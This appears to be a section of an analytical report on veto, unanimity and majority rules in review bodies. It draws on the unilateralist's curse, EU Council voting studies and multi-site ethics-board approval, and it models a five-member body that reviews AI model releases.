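In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend the kind of self-doubt that Feddersen and Pesendorfer treat as a problem. They focus mainly on groups in which any member can take a risky action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The member who most overestimates the benefits will act, even if everyone means well. They point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides.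 In their mythological example, the god Baldr has to stay in the underworld because one giantess refuses to weep for him.

In the model, each member's estimate of an action's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If five members each object whenever their own estimate is negative, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block an action whose true value is +1. To avoid this, each member should ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else supports it. If the true values of actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a member of a group of four should object only when their estimate is below −1.

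This advice helps if the body has to keep its unanimity rule, but changing the threshold can help more. In the five-reviewer example, if a dangerous release counts as 20 times as bad as a false refusal, strategic discounting reduces the total harm from mistakes by about 17%. Switching to a four-of-five threshold, with all reviewers voting on their own findings, reduces it by about 76%.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that members want the common good but disagree about what serves it, so their advice would not have restrained a government that blocked reforms on the Iraq sanctions committee to protect its own companies. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they also admit history does not clearly support their principle. A lone objector is sometimes right, and if members routinely defer to one another, the body may lose that person's information.

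### Deadlines, reasons and lists

A no-objection deadline, after which a case passes unless a member has objected, keeps members' vetoes but stops reviewers from blocking a case by forgetting it. However, a reviewer who would have objected may still be reading when time runs out. With no deadline, the five reviewers pass 0.03% of dangerous models and 59% of safe ones. With a 10-day deadline, each has a 63% chance of finishing in time, and the body passes 3.0% of dangerous models and 72% of safe ones. With a 30-day deadline, it passes 0.08% of dangerous models and 61% of safe ones. A short deadline therefore speeds up decisions partly by skipping reviews. Reviewers who expect to be late may also object just to keep a case open.

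Requiring reasons for an objection works if bad objections are harder to justify than good ones. Suppose the requirement discourages half of mistaken objections and a tenth of correct ones. Unanimity would then pass 77% of safe models and 0.17% of dangerous ones. But if it discouraged half of the correct objections too, the body would pass 7.8% of dangerous models. Correct objections could be discouraged this often if the evidence were secret, or if the risk were of a new kind that no written criterion covered. The requirement could also fail to discourage mistaken objections if members learned to paste in standard wording. Somebody therefore needs the power to reject inadequate reasons, which gives that person some control over every veto.

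An expiring hold gives a worried member time without letting them block a case forever. This safeguard fails if members can renew holds freely or take turns, since five members with one 30-day hold each could stop a case for 150 days. One solution is to require a second member to support any renewal. At least one of the five reviewers would object to a safe model in 41% of cases, but at least two would object in only 8%. For a dangerous model, at least two would object in 99.3% of cases. Once the first hold expires, this rule is equivalent to requiring four of five votes for approval.

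The rule must also specify what happens to the case when a hold expires. If the default outcome is refusal and the objector's consent is still required, the objector can continue to block approval after the hold ends.

Pre-approved categories, like the lists that exempted most Iraqi contracts from review by the sanctions committee, save members from deciding the same question repeatedly. But a body that wrongly classes a type of model as harmless lets through every model of that type until it changes the list. Developers may also design or describe products to fit an approved category. An AI list would need frequent revision because new software can give an old model new abilities, and members could keep the list out of date by vetoing revisions. Giving each entry an expiry date would reduce that risk but require members to decide some of the same questions again.

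### Settling a disagreement

A chair with the power to decide can end a deadlock quickly, but the outcome then depends heavily on who holds the post. If there were four reviewers instead of five, they would split two against two on 15% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A chair who approved every tied case would let through 18% of dangerous models, while one who refused every tied case would let through only 2.7%. The difference is much smaller for safe models, of which the first chair would let through 99.6% and the second 94.8%. When false approvals are the greater worry, a fixed rule of refusing tied cases may therefore be better than a chair whose department wants approvals.

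Escalation sends a dispute to more senior people, who can make bargains that their staff cannot. US export licensing also discourages weak appeals by requiring more senior signatures at each level. But escalation can itself put a decision on hold. In the EU, a government that objects to a proposed law on criminal justice or social security can suspend the normal procedure by referring the proposal to the European Council, the body of national leaders, according to Egmont Institute's *The Treaty of Lisbon* (2007).

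Leaders can also speed up a case without taking it over. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) argues that EU law-making moves faster when national leaders name a proposal as a priority in their summit conclusions. But leaders have limited attention, so a body that sends them every hard case will soon have a backlog of cases waiting for them.

An outside arbiter is useful when the chair and the senior officials all belong to one side. The members must normally agree on the arbiter in advance, because once a dispute begins each side will reject anyone it expects to rule against it. They must also make referral automatic. For example, the UN Secretary-General could have filled the vacant Iraqi oil overseer posts, but nobody used this solution for more than two years. Arbitration can also discourage compromise, because members who expect the arbiter to split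 the difference may take extreme positions.

### Emergency stops that expire

Some harms happen too fast for a body to vote first, so it can let any one member stop a model that is already in use, with the stop lapsing after, say, 14 days unless three of the five members confirm it. In the example, this rule would stop a dangerous model immediately in 99.97% of cases and keep it off in 94%. It would interrupt a safe model in 41% of cases but keep it off in fewer than 1%.

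For two weeks, the rule protects the public almost as well as requiring unanimity would. After that, a majority decides. The rule also puts the burden of acting on the people who ordered the stop, whereas the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter left that burden on Anthropic.

Interrupting 41% of safe models would still cause serious trouble for hospitals and businesses that rely on them. Reviewers would probably be more careful about stopping a model in use than about withholding consent, but the body might also need to penalise careless stops. One member could keep a model off indefinitely by ordering a new stop each time the old one lapsed, so a second stop should require new evidence. The body must also be able to meet within 14 days, or a dangerous model will return to use because nobody organised a vote.

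### Unanimity and majority voting in the EU

The Council of the European Union has used both unanimity and qualified majority voting, so researchers can compare the two rules on thousands of real decisions. Their main method is survival analysis, which counts a proposal still undecided when the study ended as having lasted at least that long. This avoids the weakness of BIS's average licensing times, which seem to leave out unfinished applications.

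Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, studied 5,183 European Commission proposals for binding laws, made between 1984 and 1994. By the end of 1995 the Council had decided 3,708 of them. The median time from proposal to decision was 156 days, but one proposal on value-added tax took 3,626 days, almost ten years. After allowing for the policy area, the type of law and the year, they estimated that proposals needing unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those needing only a majority. Their standard error implies a range of about 3.9 to 5.9 times.

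The voting rule is unlikely to explain all of this difference. Governments kept unanimity for the subjects on which they most feared being outvoted, and the study's broad policy categories can't fully account for how controversial each proposal was. Majority voting also seemed to help mainly with easier cases. Before controlling for other factors, Schulz and König found that proposals under majority voting were much more likely than those under unanimity to be decided during their first 300 days, but about equally likely after that.

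Giving the European Parliament a formal role made decisions take about 3.9 times as long. Schulz and König had expected this because Parliament wanted closer European integration than the governments did. The result fits Tsebelis's argument that adding a veto player whose views are far from the others' makes agreement harder.

The two procedures that involved Parliament had time limits of nine and fourteen months, which began only with the second reading. Decisions under these procedures tended to come at two different points, possibly because the limits differed. The first reading had no time limit, so anyone who wanted to delay a proposal could still do so before the second reading began.

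Golub's 1999 study of 1,262 proposals for directives from 1974 to 1995 is less favourable to reform. Directives are laws that set a goal for governments to meet in their own way. The median time to adopt one fell from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 for those made in 1978, although historians often describe the 1970s as a period of paralysis caused by national vetoes. After the 1987 reform, majority voting covered over 80% of new proposals, yet decisions slowed a little until 1991 and then much more sharply.

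The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Schulz and König report that Golub also found decisions faster under majority voting than under unanimity, and slower when Parliament had a role. Governments often made both changes in the same reform, removing one another's vetoes while giving Parliament new powers, partly to make the system more democratic. On Schulz and König's estimates, switching from unanimity to majority voting and also giving Parliament a formal role would shorten the time a proposal takes by only about 20%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, that difference is too small to distinguish from no change.

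The researchers still disagreed about method. Golub objected that an early version of Schulz and König's work mixed important laws with routine ones and did not allow for rules that changed while a proposal was pending. Schulz and König replied that directives made up less than a fifth of EU legislation, and that Golub had not controlled for policy area or for the general slowdown over time. Golub then argued in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) that all four survival studies in the field had serious flaws that made their conclusions unreliable, and fitted a new model to his own data.

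König (2008) defended the original analysis. He and Schulz had rejected Cox regression, a common technique, because its standard form assumes that a factor changes the chance of a decision by the same proportion at every point in time. Their data violated that assumption, as the fading effect of majority voting after 300 days suggests.

*The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* (Häge, 2012), a later study, used a stronger design. It treated the Lisbon Treaty, which gave Parliament equal power with the Council in more policy areas, as a natural experiment, and compared decisions before and after the change using all EU legislative processes from 2005 to 2011. The change more than doubled the time the Council took in the affected areas. Häge also notes that earlier studies, despite different samples and methods, agree that the possibility of majority voting speeds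 up decisions. The direction of that effect is therefore fairly well established, but the figure of 4.8 is not.

Members with vetoes can also block a change to majority voting. EU governments could extend majority voting to more subjects without a new treaty, but only if all of them agreed. According to SWP, a research institute in Berlin, small and medium-sized countries were resisting this because they feared that larger ones would regularly outvote them.

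### One ethics board or many

Traditionally, when medical researchers ran one study in many hospitals, an ethics board at each hospital reviewed the whole study. A board that refuses usually blocks the study only at its own hospital, so it has less power than a member of a committee that must be unanimous. But a study that needs every hospital still has to wait for the slowest board.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of a study of brain injuries across Europe. The median time from submission to approval was 114 days, and times ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a British centre. Centres that needed only local approval waited a median of 50 days, compared with 138 for those that needed approval from a central board.

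The "central" group in that result combined several different systems, so the result doesn't necessarily favour many local boards over one central board. The median was 98 days where one central approval was enough for the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals also had to conduct an extensive local review. Adding a central board without removing the local ones therefore seems to be the slowest arrangement. However, each of these groups had only 10 to 17 centres, and the comparison is between countries, so differences in national law or staffing could also explain much of the gap.

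US rules have required a single ethics review board for many multi-site studies since 2018. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023) reports that many of the expected benefits had not yet appeared, and that many researchers felt the policy had shifted their work or even increased it. Institutions did not yet have the systems to test whether studies were starting sooner. *ACTIV trials* reports that many hospitals kept their own extra reviews during the Covid-19 pandemic despite the single-board rule, so a reform that removes a formal veto can leave several informal ones in place.

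Some studies suggest that the board's decision is only a small part of the wait. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, the boards took 14 days to approve them, and the sites took another 30 days to start work. Instant approval would have shortened the whole process by only about 16%.

Better administration can save more time than a new voting rule. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* reports that the median approval time for a study in 48 US veterans' hospitals fell from 255 days to 94 between two phases of recruitment. The researchers mainly credited an experienced ethics-board employee who had joined their coordinating centre. Most of the wait came from a separate research committee, not the ethics boards. There was no comparison group, and the hospitals may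 also have learned from the first phase. The same article cites another trial in which agreements to share one review cut the average approval time from over six months to one month.

Deadlines affect even the paperwork for joining a single-board system. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a US network for stroke research. In 2014, hospitals took a median of 27 days to sign the agreement accepting the central board's decisions. When the network asked them to sign a new agreement well before the old one expired, they took more than 100 days on average. Linke and colleagues thought the main reason was the lack of urgency, though out-of-date contact details also caused delays. The network also gives low-risk studies a faster review, and it added a second board for some studies because the first could not hire staff quickly enough.

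There are reasons besides speed to prefer one arrangement over another. Local board members interviewed for *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* wanted to keep their own reviews because they knew their patients and their researchers' track records. Others argue that duplicate reviews can make patients less safe. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial which warned that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review the same study. In the five-reviewer example, adding reviewers would then make each of them less careful. If five reviewers each passed 50% of dangerous models because they trusted the others to catch problems, requiring unanimous approval would let through 3.1%, while two careful reviewers who each passed 10% would let through only 1%.
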